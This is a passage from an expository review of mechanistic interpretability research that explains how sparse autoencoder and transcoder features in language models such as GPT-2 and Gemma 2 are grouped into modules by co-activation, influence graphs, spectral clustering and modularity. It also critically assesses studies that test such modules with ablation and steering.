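# Finding modules among sparse autoencoder and transcoder features in language models

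## Features, the graphs that connect them, and what counts as a module

A language model such as GPT-2 splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a list of numbers for each token, called its activation vector, through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to this vector twice. First, an attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens. Then an MLP block, a small network with one wide hidden layer, processes each token separately. A neuron is one coordinate of that hidden layer. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

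Interpretability researchers want to explain in human terms how a language model gets from text to a prediction. Neurons are awkward units for this, so much recent work instead uses features, which are entries in a dictionary that a second network learns from the model's activations. A dictionary can contain tens of thousands of features, too many to read one at a time, so a natural next step is to sort them into modules. A module is a group of units more strongly related to each other than to the rest. "Related" can mean several things, and the groups depend on which meaning a researcher picks.

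### Why neurons respond to unrelated things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire on several things with no obvious connection. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 could write a short explanation capturing more than half the variance in activity for only 5,203 of GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons, or under 2 per cent.

The usual explanation is superposition. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are almost perpendicular. A model could therefore represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. The features would then interfere with each other, since one active feature makes others look slightly active. If each feature is rarely active, this interference is rare, and a nonlinearity can filter it out when it is small.

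Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed superposition in a network small enough to draw. They trained it to compress five synthetic features of varying importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored extra ones and tolerated the interference. A purely linear version never stored extra features. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". A polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition, because features could be few and perpendicular and still not line up with the neurons.

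### Sparse autoencoders describe a state, transcoders imitate a computation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find those directions. It rests on assumptions that Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, spell out: the network computes distinct features, each feature is a single direction, features combine by simple addition, and only a few are active at once. Under those assumptions an activation vector x has the form

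x = Σ fᵢ dᵢ + b + error

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how strongly that feature fires on this token, and b is a fixed offset. Nearly all the fᵢ are zero. The error is whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

An encoder computes the fᵢ from x with a matrix multiplication and a ReLU, and a decoder adds up the directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained their autoencoders to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the fᵢ. A heavier penalty means fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. One SAE that Li and colleagues studied has about 16,000 features, and an average of 41 fire per token. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) gave their dictionaries 64 times as many features as the activation vector has dimensions,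 and the reconstruction errors still accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance.

Some of the resulting features have narrow, interpretable roles. Cunningham and colleagues found one that fires on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the score of "s" as the next token, which fits that interpretation. It doesn't fire on every apostrophe, and other features cover "I'll" and "don't". This was an early hint that a dictionary may divide a concept in unintended ways. Feature splitting and feature absorption are named forms of this problem. On an automated interpretability score, the SAE features scored clearly higher than the alternatives in early layers but barely higher in the last one.

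An SAE describes a state, in the sense that it lists what is present in the vector at one point. How an MLP block turned the features before it into the features after it remains open. A transcoder goes after that step. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a wide, sparsely active network to take the MLP block's input and produce its output, with this loss:

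‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

TC(x) is the transcoder's output, zᵢ is the activation of feature i, and λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. An SAE differs only in its target, which is its own input. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines what makes it fire, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output when it fires.

Why bother? Suppose a researcher has SAE features on both sides of an MLP block and sees, on one sentence, that a feature for Polish surnames drives some feature after the block. Would English surnames drive it too? One sentence can't settle this, because the derivative through the MLP block changes with every input. Between transcoder features in two different layers the direct contribution is much simpler:

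contribution of i to j = zᵢ × (decoder vector of i · encoder vector of j)

Only zᵢ depends on the text. The dot product is fixed once training ends, so it applies to every input. If zᵢ is 3 and the dot product is 0.2, feature i adds 0.6 to what feature j receives. (This covers the direct path at a single token. Paths through attention heads bring in an attention score, which again depends on the text.)

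The dictionaries in this literature come in two designs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses per-layer transcoders, one for each MLP block, with 163,840 features each. A cross-layer transcoder reads the input of one MLP block and contributes to the outputs of that block and all later ones.

In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 random SAE features, so the change of target did not make the features less interpretable there. It is less clear whether a transcoder imitates the MLP block's inner workings or only its outputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked at 13 open-source transcoders and found that a substantial fraction of the active features in late layers closely match individual neurons. The other features vary more between training runs and don't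 match the MLP's Jacobian, which gives how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. A fixed dot product between two transcoder features therefore describes the model only to the extent that the transcoder imitates the MLP.

### Firing together, influencing, and having the same effect

The loosest relation between two features is co-activation, meaning that they fire together. A definition of co-activation has to specify a time scale. Li and colleagues count two features as co-occurring if both fire anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stricter criterion, linking features in adjacent layers only if their activations across the tokens of a single prompt have a correlation above 0.9.

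Direct influence is meant to be a causal relation, with a direction and a sign that can be negative. For transcoders, the product above gives this influence. For SAE features, Marks and colleagues start from the effect of an intervention, such as replacing a unit's activation on "The teacher" with its value on "The teachers" and measuring how much the relative probability of "is" and "are" changes. Doing this for every feature would take too long, so they estimate the effect as the derivative times the change in activation, and they estimate the links between features in a similar way. The estimate is good except in the earliest layers, where it is too small, so they sum derivatives over ten intermediate points.

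Two features can also have similar effects without either one influencing the other. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives every unit two lists of numbers per prompt. One records how much each input token contributed to the unit's activation, and the other records how much the unit contributed to each of the top logits. Units count as similar if their lists, treated as vectors, point the same way. The units in the experiments are neurons, though the method doesn't require them to be.

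An invented example shows how these relations can differ for the same features. It has three features: "China", which fires in text about the country; "capital city"; and "say Beijing", which fires just before the model outputs that word. In 1,000 blocks of text, "China" fires in 40, "capital city" in 50 and "say Beijing" in 20. "China" and "say Beijing" share 18 blocks, "China" and "capital city" share 5, and "capital city" and "say Beijing" share 4. For each pair, the first column of numbers below gives the number of shared blocks divided by the number in which either feature fires.

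The other two columns come from the prompt "The capital city of China is". "China" and "capital city" each feed "say Beijing" with equal strength and aren't connected to each other. "China" adds 1 to the logit of Beijing and 2 to that of Shanghai, "capital city" adds 2 to Beijing and 1 to Madrid, and "say Beijing" adds 3 to Beijing alone. The last column is the cosine similarity of these logit effects, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are orthogonal.

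| Pair | Firing together | Direct influence | Similar output effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, capital city | 0.06 | 0 | 0.40 |
| China, say Beijing | 0.43 | 1 | 0.45 |
| capital city, say Beijing | 0.06 | 1 | 0.89 |

Grouping features that fire together puts "China" with "say Beijing" and leaves out "capital city". Grouping by direct influence joins all three. Grouping by similar output effects puts "capital city" with "say Beijing" and leaves out "China". All three groupings are valid, but they are useful for different questions. The time scale also matters. If each feature fired on a different token of the prompt, the strict correlation that Deng and colleagues use would put all three in separate groups.

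### Two ways of cutting the graph

One can read the groups off a table for three features, but with thousands, researchers treat the features as nodes in a graph, weight each edge by the strength of the relation between its two features, and run a clustering algorithm. The two standard methods assume that weights are symmetric and nonnegative. Influence has a direction and can be negative, so researchers have to decide how to handle direction and sign before clustering.

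Spectral clustering begins with an affinity matrix W, whose entries say how similar each pair of units is. A unit's degree is the sum of its row in W, and D is the diagonal matrix of these degrees. The normalised Laplacian is L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix. The algorithm takes the eigenvectors of L with the k smallest eigenvalues, which give each unit k coordinates, and then runs k-means to sort the units into k clusters around k centres. Von Luxburg (2007) explains why this works in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*. If the graph consists of k disconnected pieces, exactly k eigenvalues are zero, and their eigenvectors show which piece each unit belongs to. If a few weak edges join the pieces, the eigenvectors change only slightly, and k-means can still recover the pieces. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) applied a version of this procedure to neural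 networks, and both Li and colleagues and Arora and colleagues use it on their own units. However, the user has to choose k, and the algorithm returns k clusters even if the graph has no distinct groups.

Community detection takes the number of groups from the graph. It looks for the division with the highest modularity score, Q, a measure that goes back to Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. For weighted graphs, Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, write it as

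Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m] δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between units i and j, kᵢ is the total weight of the edges at unit i, and m is the total edge weight in the graph. The last factor is 1 if the two units are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the weight expected between i and j by chance, given the total edge weight at each. So Q is the share of edge weight inside groups minus the share expected by chance. Finding the best division exactly is computationally hard, but the Louvain method of Blondel and colleagues is a fast approximation. It starts with every unit in its own group, moves units one at a time to whichever neighbouring group raises Q most, then merges each group into a single node and repeats until Q stops increasing.

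In the invented example, the influence graph has two edges of weight 1, so m = 2. Keeping all three features together gives Q = 0. Splitting off "capital city" leaves half the edge weight inside a group, compared with an expected five eighths, so Q = −1/8. No division gives a Q above zero. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, considers it a strength of maximizing modularity that it can leave a network undivided, which spectral clustering with k = 2 cannot do.

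*Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* showed that even purely random graphs can have a high Q, because there are so many ways to divide a graph that some division will fit the chance placement of its edges. In *Modularity and random graphs*, McDiarmid and Skerman (2025) show that the best Q approaches 1 for random graphs with an average of about one edge per node or fewer, and beyond that falls roughly as one over the square root of the average. Pruned feature graphs can also be sparse, so their Q should be compared with the best Q of a random graph with similar density and degrees. A random division of the same graph is too weak a baseline, because its expected Q is below zero and almost any other division will beat it.

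Q also has a resolution limit. McDiarmid and Skerman prove that in a graph with m edges, the division with the highest Q never splits a disconnected piece with fewer than √(2m) edges. In a graph of 20,000 edges, a disconnected piece made of two tight groups joined by a single edge therefore stays whole if it has fewer than 200 edges. Louvain's result also depends on the order in which it visits the nodes. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports ten runs on a graph of GPT-2's attention heads. Q ranged only from 0.264 to 0.285, but group membership varied more. On an index where 1 means identical groups, agreement with the reference run averaged 0.84 and once dropped to 0.67.

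### Three tests for a proposed module

The groups that either algorithm returns are only candidate modules. One test is separation, which requires that the units in a group be more tightly related to each other than to the rest, compared with a suitable random graph, and that the group persist under a new seed or a slightly different threshold. Passing shows separation only under the chosen relation. For example, the pair "China" and "say Beijing" would pass if the relation were co-activation but fail if it were based on output effects.

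Another test is whether the group has a single role that someone can describe. A common check is to have one language model write a description and a second model predict the group's activity from that description alone, then correlate the predicted activity with the actual activity. Reading the existing labels of the member features takes less work but is much less reliable. Deng and colleagues found that none of the groups they extracted from prompts about Spain had a feature whose label mentioned Spain, and some groups for the word "beautiful" contained features labelled as being about Scotland. It's hard to tell from this whether the groups or the labels were bad.

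The most demanding test is intervention. A researcher ablates the group, setting its units to zero or to their average, or steers with it by raising them, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. The prediction must be specific, because zeroing almost any set of active features will change something. If a group stands for China, then removing it when the model is asked for China's capital should make the model name a different capital. Deng and colleagues saw this in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, where Madrid, Warsaw and Rome replaced Beijing.

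A group that passes this test may still fail on separation. For translation and verb tasks, Deng and colleagues could not get the predicted changes from single groups, so they merged several that seemed relevant and intervened on them together. Merging makes the predicted effect easier to obtain, and it weakens the claim that the graph alone identified the module.

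## Features that fire in the same documents: the lobes of Gemma 2 2B

Co-activation is the easiest relation to measure, since it requires only a record of which features fire where. Li and colleagues measured it for every pair of features in one dictionary and divided the dictionary into a few large groups. They call these lobes, by analogy with the brain, where neurons with related functions tend to sit near each other. For an SAE feature, the rough equivalent of physical location is its decoder direction in activation space. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether features that fire in the same documents also point in similar directions.

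### From firings to groups

The dictionary is the SAE described earlier, which has about 16,000 features and reads the activation vector at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Li and colleagues ran the model on 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large public collection of text that includes code, scientific papers and chat logs. They counted a feature as firing if its coefficient fᵢ was above 1, which leaves out weak activations.

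They took at most 1,024 tokens from each document and cut them into blocks of 256, which gave up to 200,000 blocks in total. For each pair of features, they counted the blocks in which both fired. This is a loose criterion, because an average of 41 features fire on each token, so a block contains roughly 10,000 firings before the threshold removes the weak ones. A feature for semicolons and a feature for function names could co-occur in nearly every block of code without ever firing on the same token.

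Li and colleagues converted the counts into an affinity for each pair and ran spectral clustering with scikit-learn's default settings. They varied the number of groups and mapped the divisions into two and three. The clustering did not use the decoder directions, so comparing the lobes with those directions afterwards was not circular.

### Six ways to score a pair

Raw co-occurrence counts would be a poor measure of affinity, because a feature that fires in almost every block co-occurs with everything. Li and colleagues tried five measures that handle this differently. The table below adds pointwise mutual information, which they did not use but which is common in other work on co-activation.

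Suppose that in 1,000 blocks, feature A fires in 100, feature B fires in 50, both fire in 40, and neither fires in 890. In the formulas, N is the number of blocks, a and b are the numbers in which A and B fire, s is the number in which both fire, and z is the number in which neither fires. The last column is for two unrelated features that each fire in 100 of the 1,000 blocks. By chance, both would fire in 10 blocks and neither would fire in 810.

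| Measure | Formula | A and B | Two independent features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | s / (a + b − s) | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Dice coefficient | 2s / (a + b) | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Overlap coefficient | s / min(a, b) | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Simple matching coefficient | (s + z) / N | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Phi coefficient | (Ns − ab) / √(ab(N − a)(N − b)) | 0.54 | 0 |
| Pointwise mutual information | log₂(Ns / ab) | 3 bits | 0 bits |

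The "China" example used Jaccard similarity to measure firing together. Dice is a rescaled version of Jaccard and ranks pairs in the same order. The overlap coefficient divides by the count of the rarer feature, so it is high for A and B because B rarely fires without A. It is also high for any pair in which one feature is very common. A feature unrelated to B that fires in 900 blocks would share about 45 of B's 50 blocks, for an overlap of 0.90.

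Simple matching counts blocks where neither feature fires as agreement, so two independent features score 0.82. This inflates scores more as features get rarer. Two features that each fire in 10 blocks and never together score 0.98, which is higher than the score for A and B.

Phi is the correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables. Its numerator compares the number of shared blocks with the number expected by chance, so phi is zero for independent features, however often they fire. For A and B, the numerator is 40,000 − 5,000 = 35,000 and the denominator is about 65,400. But phi can be low even when one feature never fires without the other. If a broad feature fires in 500 blocks and a narrow one fires in 10 of those 500 and nowhere else, phi is only 0.10. Phi can also be negative, which causes the same problem for spectral clustering as negative influence does.

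Pointwise mutual information also compares the overlap with chance, but as a ratio. A and B would share 5 blocks by chance and actually share 40, which is eight times as many, or 3 bits. Its weakness is that it can give rare features high scores on little evidence. Two features that each fire only once, in the same block, score about 10 bits.

### Code and mathematics on one side, English on the other

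With phi as the affinity, clustering the dictionary into two groups gave roughly equal parts, one mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three groups, the code and mathematics lobe stayed largely intact, while the English lobe split into one part for short messages and dialogue, such as chat rooms and parliamentary proceedings, and another for scientific papers. All five affinity measures produced some version of the code and mathematics lobe.

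To label the lobes, Li and colleagues ran another 10,000 documents through the model. For each block, they recorded which lobe had the highest proportion of its features firing. They then counted how often each lobe ranked first for each document type, using the types provided by The Pile. Using proportions rather than counts keeps a lobe from ranking first just because it has more features.

The labels are reasonable descriptions but weak evidence for modules. The algorithm grouped features that fire in the same blocks, and blocks of code resemble each other, so some group was bound to be most active on code. The lobes also depend on what is in The Pile. A collection of novels and court rulings would presumably give different lobes, because the features for code would hardly ever fire.

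### What 954 standard deviations means

Li and colleagues compared the lobes with the decoder directions in two ways. First, they ran spectral clustering again with the cosine similarity between decoder directions as the affinity. They measured how well the new groups matched the lobes using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical divisions and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Second, they trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on 80 per cent of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction. They tested it on the other 20 per cent and averaged the accuracy over lobes so that each lobe counted equally.

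Phi gave the best match on both the mutual information and the classifier tests, perhaps because it corrects for how often each feature fires. Li and colleagues then built a null model for each test. They shuffled the labels of the geometric clusters for the mutual information and replaced the decoder directions with random ones for the classifier. The real results were 954 and 74 standard deviations above these baselines, respectively, and Li and colleagues conclude that the lobes are "real and not a statistical fluke".

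These numbers measure how confident one can be that some relation exists. They are much less informative about its strength, because with 16,000 features even weak agreement is far beyond chance. Suppose two methods each split 16,000 features into equal halves and put 64 per cent of them on the same side, where chance would give 50 per cent. The adjusted mutual information would be only about 0.06, but that is around 950 standard deviations above shuffled labels. A division into more groups would need closer agreement to reach the same figure. The adjusted mutual information and the classifier's accuracy are therefore better guides to the strength of the match than the standard deviations.

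Features with close decoder directions also tend to have higher phi coefficients than random pairs, which is a looser sign of the same relation. The tendency is stronger at layer 12 than at layer 0. Li and colleagues claim a match between firing and geometry only at a coarse enough scale, and they say they have not explained why the structure forms.

### A gradient of topics would also pass

Both null models remove all connection between co-occurrence and geometry. Beating them shows that the two are related, but it is far from enough to show that the features form separate groups.

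Suppose every feature has a position on a scale from 0, for features that fire only in code, to 1, for features that fire only in conversation, and that the features are spread evenly along it. Features with similar positions fire in many of the same blocks and have similar decoder directions. Spectral clustering with k = 2 will cut this scale near the middle, whether it uses co-occurrence or geometry. The two divisions will agree closely, and a classifier will predict the lobe of most features correctly, with errors mainly near the cut. Both results will be many standard deviations above the null models. But features at 0.49 and 0.51 will be in different lobes despite being nearly identical, because the only boundary between the lobes is the algorithm's cut.

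A test for discrete modules needs a null model in which features vary gradually rather than forming groups. One could simulate features spread evenly along a few topic scales, cluster them the same way, and check whether the real features form more clearly separated groups than the simulated ones. Alternatively, three weakly linked groups should produce a clear gap between the third and fourth smallest eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, so one could check for that gap.

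The researchers also chose the number of groups. The third lobe came mainly from dividing the English one. Nested modules would produce that split, but a continuous scale might too, because the second cut has to fall on one side or the other of the first.

Li and colleagues also did not intervene on a lobe. The obvious experiment would be to set the code and mathematics features to zero and check whether the model gets worse at predicting code but stays about as good at predicting parliamentary debates. Even a positive result would be hard to interpret with only two groups, because the intervention would remove roughly half the dictionary. It seems better to treat the lobes as a map of which kinds of text the features fire on, since we can't tell from co-occurrence counts whether the model uses the lobes as components.

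### Narrowing the window to one token

The block length affects the result at least as much as the choice of formula. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and counted two features as co-occurring only if they fired on the same token. They scored pairs by Jaccard similarity and then deleted weak edges, raising the threshold until no connected component of the graph had more than 200 features.

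Most features did not join a cluster. The remaining clusters were small and had much narrower subjects than the lobes. One in Gemma 2 2B covers quantifiers such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". When the features for "some of" and "all of" fire together, the text tends to have an intermediate meaning, such as "many of", and it moves towards "almost all of" as the "some of" feature weakens. Another cluster, in GPT-2, covers the uses of "how", and several of its features fire at once when the meaning is ambiguous. In these cases the group carries information that no single feature does, although Clarke and colleagues found that most features in the clusters still made sense individually.

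The number of isolated features depends partly on the 200-feature cap, since a looser cap would leave more edges in place. But Clarke and colleagues also compared the raw co-occurrence rates with the rates expected if features fired independently. Many pairs fired together less often than expected, and a minority fired together more often. Pairs that fired together more often than expected became less common in wider dictionaries, and the clusters became smaller.

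Two studies grouped features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B by co-activation and got very different results. Counting co-activation within blocks of 256 tokens gives a few lobes that cover the whole dictionary, while counting it at single tokens gives small clusters that leave out most features. The results are compatible because features can fire in the same documents but on different tokens, as features for code syntax, variable names and comments do.

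### Grouping by the text around a feature

*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) compares features by the text in which they fire, without requiring them to fire together. It examines 2,048 of the 24,576 features in an SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, using about 79,000 tokens of synthetic text generated from templates for code, web addresses, e-mail headers, several languages and other styles.

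The method builds a separate graph for each feature. The nodes are the 30 tokens that appear most often near the feature's strong activations, and an edge joins two tokens that occur together in those stretches of text at least three times. Each node's label records how often its token co-occurs with the others, but not which token it is. The method then replaces each label with a weighted average of its neighbours' labels, does this three times in total, and compares features by their histograms of final labels. Two features therefore count as similar if their surrounding tokens are connected in a similar pattern, even if the tokens are different and the features never fire in the same document. Finally, the method compresses these similarities to two dimensions and runs k-means with ten clusters, a number again fixed in advance.

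Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues evaluated the clusters by purity. They labelled each feature by the main type of character in its top tokens, such as letters or symbols, and calculated the share of features whose label matched the majority in their cluster. Clusters based on the token graphs scored 0.760, those based on decoder direction scored 0.754, and those based on a plain count of each feature's top tokens scored 0.854.

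The first two figures are less impressive than they look. Clustering by decoder direction gave no cluster in which alphabetic features were the largest type, so its 0.754 is probably just the share of symbolic features in the sample. Putting all 2,048 features in one group would then score the same. The token graphs produced one mainly alphabetic cluster, but only 51.6 per cent of its 161 features were alphabetic, and the plain token count reached 0.749 on the same measure. When Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues removed the edges from the graphs, the alphabetic cluster disappeared, so the connections between tokens contribute something. The effect is small and the measure is crude. They describe the method as a complement to token counts and make no claim about what the clusters do inside the model.

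### Do co-activation modules have causal content?

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) looks for modules outside language, in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. It links SAE features by pointwise mutual information and groups them with Leiden, a refinement of the Louvain algorithm. This produced 141 modules across 18 layers, which together covered 96 to 99.5 per cent of the features. Kendiukhov warns that with so few modules per layer, shared membership "may be nearly unavoidable". Suppressing a regulatory gene changed the features for its known targets in only 3 of 48 cases, so Kendiukhov concludes that the model has learned which genes are active together but little about which genes control which.

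A later study of Gemma 2 2B, *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026), used a rule to choose the number of groups and also intervened on the groups. It clustered SAE features by which tasks in a large collection activate them. The study tried between 10 and 300 groups and scored each division on how good the clustering was, how well the groups could be described, and how little they duplicated each other. The best score was at 270 groups. This method is more principled than picking two or three groups by eye, but the score partly measures how easy the groups are to describe, and 270 is close to the top of the range tested.

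Sun and colleagues then changed the activity of individual groups and found that the model's outputs tended to shift in the direction each group's description predicted. Suppressing groups linked to a capability also lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated groups did. This second comparison is weaker than it appears because they had linked groups to capabilities using the effects of interventions, along with activity and descriptions. Still, these experiments test whether the groups affect the model's behavior, which Li and colleagues did not test for the lobes.

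## Features that fire together across layers: components for countries, words and relations

The lobes describe a single layer of Gemma 2 2B. Deng and colleagues studied the same model but linked features across all 26 layers. They then switched the resulting groups off and on to see whether the model's answers changed as expected.

### An earlier graph of GPT-2 Small

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024), Balcells, Lerner and colleagues had already built a graph of correlations between features in adjacent layers. They ran GPT-2 Small on 10 million tokens of The Pile and compared every SAE feature with every feature in the next layer, using correlation and several measures of how often the two fired together.

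Many features have a near-copy in the next layer. A feature for words about panic runs through the first six layers, with a correlation of at least 0.96 between consecutive layers. This is expected because a direction stays in the activation vector until a later layer cancels it. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) describes most features in this vector as relatively unchanged across layers. The proportion depends on how closely features must match. With a correlation threshold of 0.95, Balcells and colleagues found that more than half the features appeared or disappeared at each layer.

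When they ran Louvain and Leiden on the graph, the simplest communities were chains of these copies, with one feature per layer. They also zeroed some of the earlier features and found that the correlation between two features only weakly predicted the effect on the later one. They warn that a correlation may be spurious if the two features fire together fewer than about ten times, which happens even with 10 million tokens because features fire rarely. Deng and colleagues computed their correlations from one short prompt at a time.

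### From one prompt to a set of components

To find the features involved in recalling China's capital, Deng and colleagues gave the model three complete sentences stating the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, followed by "The capital city of China is". They recorded SAE features at every layer, from dictionaries of 16,384 features each, and built a graph in four steps:

1. At each layer, keep every feature that ranks among the five most active on at least one token.
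2. Link two of these features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9.
3. Delete features that fire on more than 1 per cent of tokens in a large body of text, then delete any feature that has no links.
4. Treat each connected piece of the remaining graph as a candidate module, or component.

The method doesn't maximise a modularity score or require choosing a number of groups, so the 0.9 threshold largely determines the groups. The third step removes features that are active in many different contexts, because they would connect components that have little else in common. These features are still important, since ablating them made the model's output incoherent.

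Deng and colleagues then set each component to zero and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Usually two or three components had a much larger effect than the rest. The prompts about China's capital and its currency had the same strongest component. For each country or translated word, they kept only the features that its components shared across relations, and they built the relation components in the same way.

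### Making the model answer a different question

The main test combines ablation and steering. Deng and colleagues removed the component for a concept in the prompt and amplified another component, setting each of its features to a fixed fraction of that feature's highest recorded activation. They counted a trial as a success if the model gave the answer that fitted the amplified component. For example, they asked the model for the main language of China while removing the China component and amplifying the Nigeria one. The model gave "English" a probability of 71 per cent, with Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo among the next most likely answers.

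The model answered every question correctly before any intervention. The table shows how often steering succeeded in changing the concept (the country or word), the relation (what the question asks about it), or both.

| Task | Concept | Relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts: 10 countries; capital, currency, language | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation: 11 words; Spanish, French, German | 75% | 98% | 64% |
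| Verb transformation: 8 verbs; 5 relations | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The results for countries are strong, and they held up in Gemma 2 9B, a larger model of the same family, where the rates were 93, 97 and 92 per cent. Deng and colleagues repeated only the country task there. An earlier version of the paper, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, also covered only countries, which proved the easiest of the three tasks. Some results for countries were far below the average. Steering to Japan's currency by changing both components worked 22 per cent of the time in the smaller model, and steering to Russia's currency worked 11 per cent of the time in the larger one.

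Most translation failures were near misses, such as a wrong word in the right language. The oddest failures involved the word "fish". When Deng and colleagues removed the "fish" component and steered towards "here", the model produced the Spanish or German word for "sea". When they steered towards "run" in Spanish, it produced a word for "river". The component evidently didn't contain everything the model had activated about fish, and what remained seems to have mixed with the new concept.

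### Why synonyms, antonyms and past tenses failed

The averages for verbs combine very different results.

| Relation requested | Verb changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 61% | 0% | 2% |
| Antonym | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Past tense | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| Capitalise | 18% | 31% | 16% |
| First letter | 57% | 81% | 79% |

The marking was lenient, so it can't explain the zeros. The accepted synonyms of "sink" included "basin" and "destination", and the accepted antonyms of "possess" included "disarray". Steering towards a relation usually broke the model, and Deng and colleagues classed 98 of the 127 failures as nonsense. In one attempt to produce a past tense, the most likely next token was a circled cross, and a fragment of code was also among the most likely. Choosing the steering strength separately for each relation raised the success rate for capitalisation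 to 50 per cent, but past tense reached only 3 per cent, and synonyms and antonyms stayed at zero.

Deng and colleagues suggest that the successful components work by promoting a class of tokens, such as cities or French words. Amplifying a component pushes the activation vector in much the same direction whatever the verb is. That can make any city more likely, but a fixed push can't produce both "shatter" for "break" and "conceal" for "hide". The high rate for first letters fits this account, since single letters are a small class of tokens and the verb's features can help select the right one.

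The account works less well for the past tense, because past-tense verbs are also a recognisable class. Deng and colleagues argue that a module for promoting them would be inefficient when every verb has a past tense, and that attention heads probably promote them instead. They cite earlier research that captured antonyms and past tenses with vectors taken from attention heads. If they are right, the method is poorly suited to these relations, because it links features by comparing them on the same token and can miss a computation in which an attention head carries information from one token to another.

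Some components also seem to have a different role from the one their name suggests. Steering towards the past tense of "sink" produced "sought" and "slid", so that component may represent words beginning with "s". Steering towards capitalisation produced phrases like "The Past Tense Of The Word", which looks more like a title style than an operation on a particular verb. The automatic descriptions of the features were little help, and some components for translation languages had descriptions about programming.

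### Concepts early, relations late

Eight of the ten country components begin in the first layer, as do all the word and verb components. The components for "China" and "love" extend through nearly every layer, while those for "Nigeria" and "red" are concentrated in the early and middle layers. Most relation components appear only in the last quarter to half of the network. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents concrete entities first and abstract relations later.

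The method itself may produce part of this pattern. The early layers presumably have features that fire on the word "capital", while a later feature that prepares the model to name a city should fire on "is", the last token before the answer. The early features would hardly correlate with the later one across the prompt, even if they indirectly caused it. So a relation may appear to begin late because the graph can't connect its early features to its late ones. This problem doesn't arise for a country if enough of its features keep firing on its name from layer to layer.

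Removing a single later-layer feature had more effect for the country relations, past tense and first letter, while removing an earlier-layer one had more effect for translation languages and capitalisation.

In a side experiment, Deng and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for the class, order and family of 26 animals. The component from the class question was generally contained in the one from the order question, which was contained in the one from the family question. Clustering the animals by how much their family components overlapped gave a fairly accurate taxonomy, with most mistakes at the order and family levels. They left this experiment out of the main results because the model often gets the taxonomy wrong and steering worked poorly. The nesting is still interesting because the method was not designed to find it.

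### What a correlation over thirty tokens can establish

Deng and colleagues do not test how their correlation threshold behaves on short prompts, so the following calculation is not theirs. The capital-city prompt has about 30 tokens. If each feature is either off or fires at a fixed strength, the correlation between two features is the phi coefficient used for the lobes, counted over tokens instead of blocks.

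If features A and B each fire once, on the same token, their correlation is exactly 1, however strongly each one fires. If B also fires on one other token at the same strength, the correlation falls to 28/√1,624, or about 0.69, well below the threshold.

| Tokens where A fires | Tokens where B fires | Tokens in common | Correlation | Linked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | yes |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.69 | no |
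| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | yes |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.85 | no |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.47 | no |

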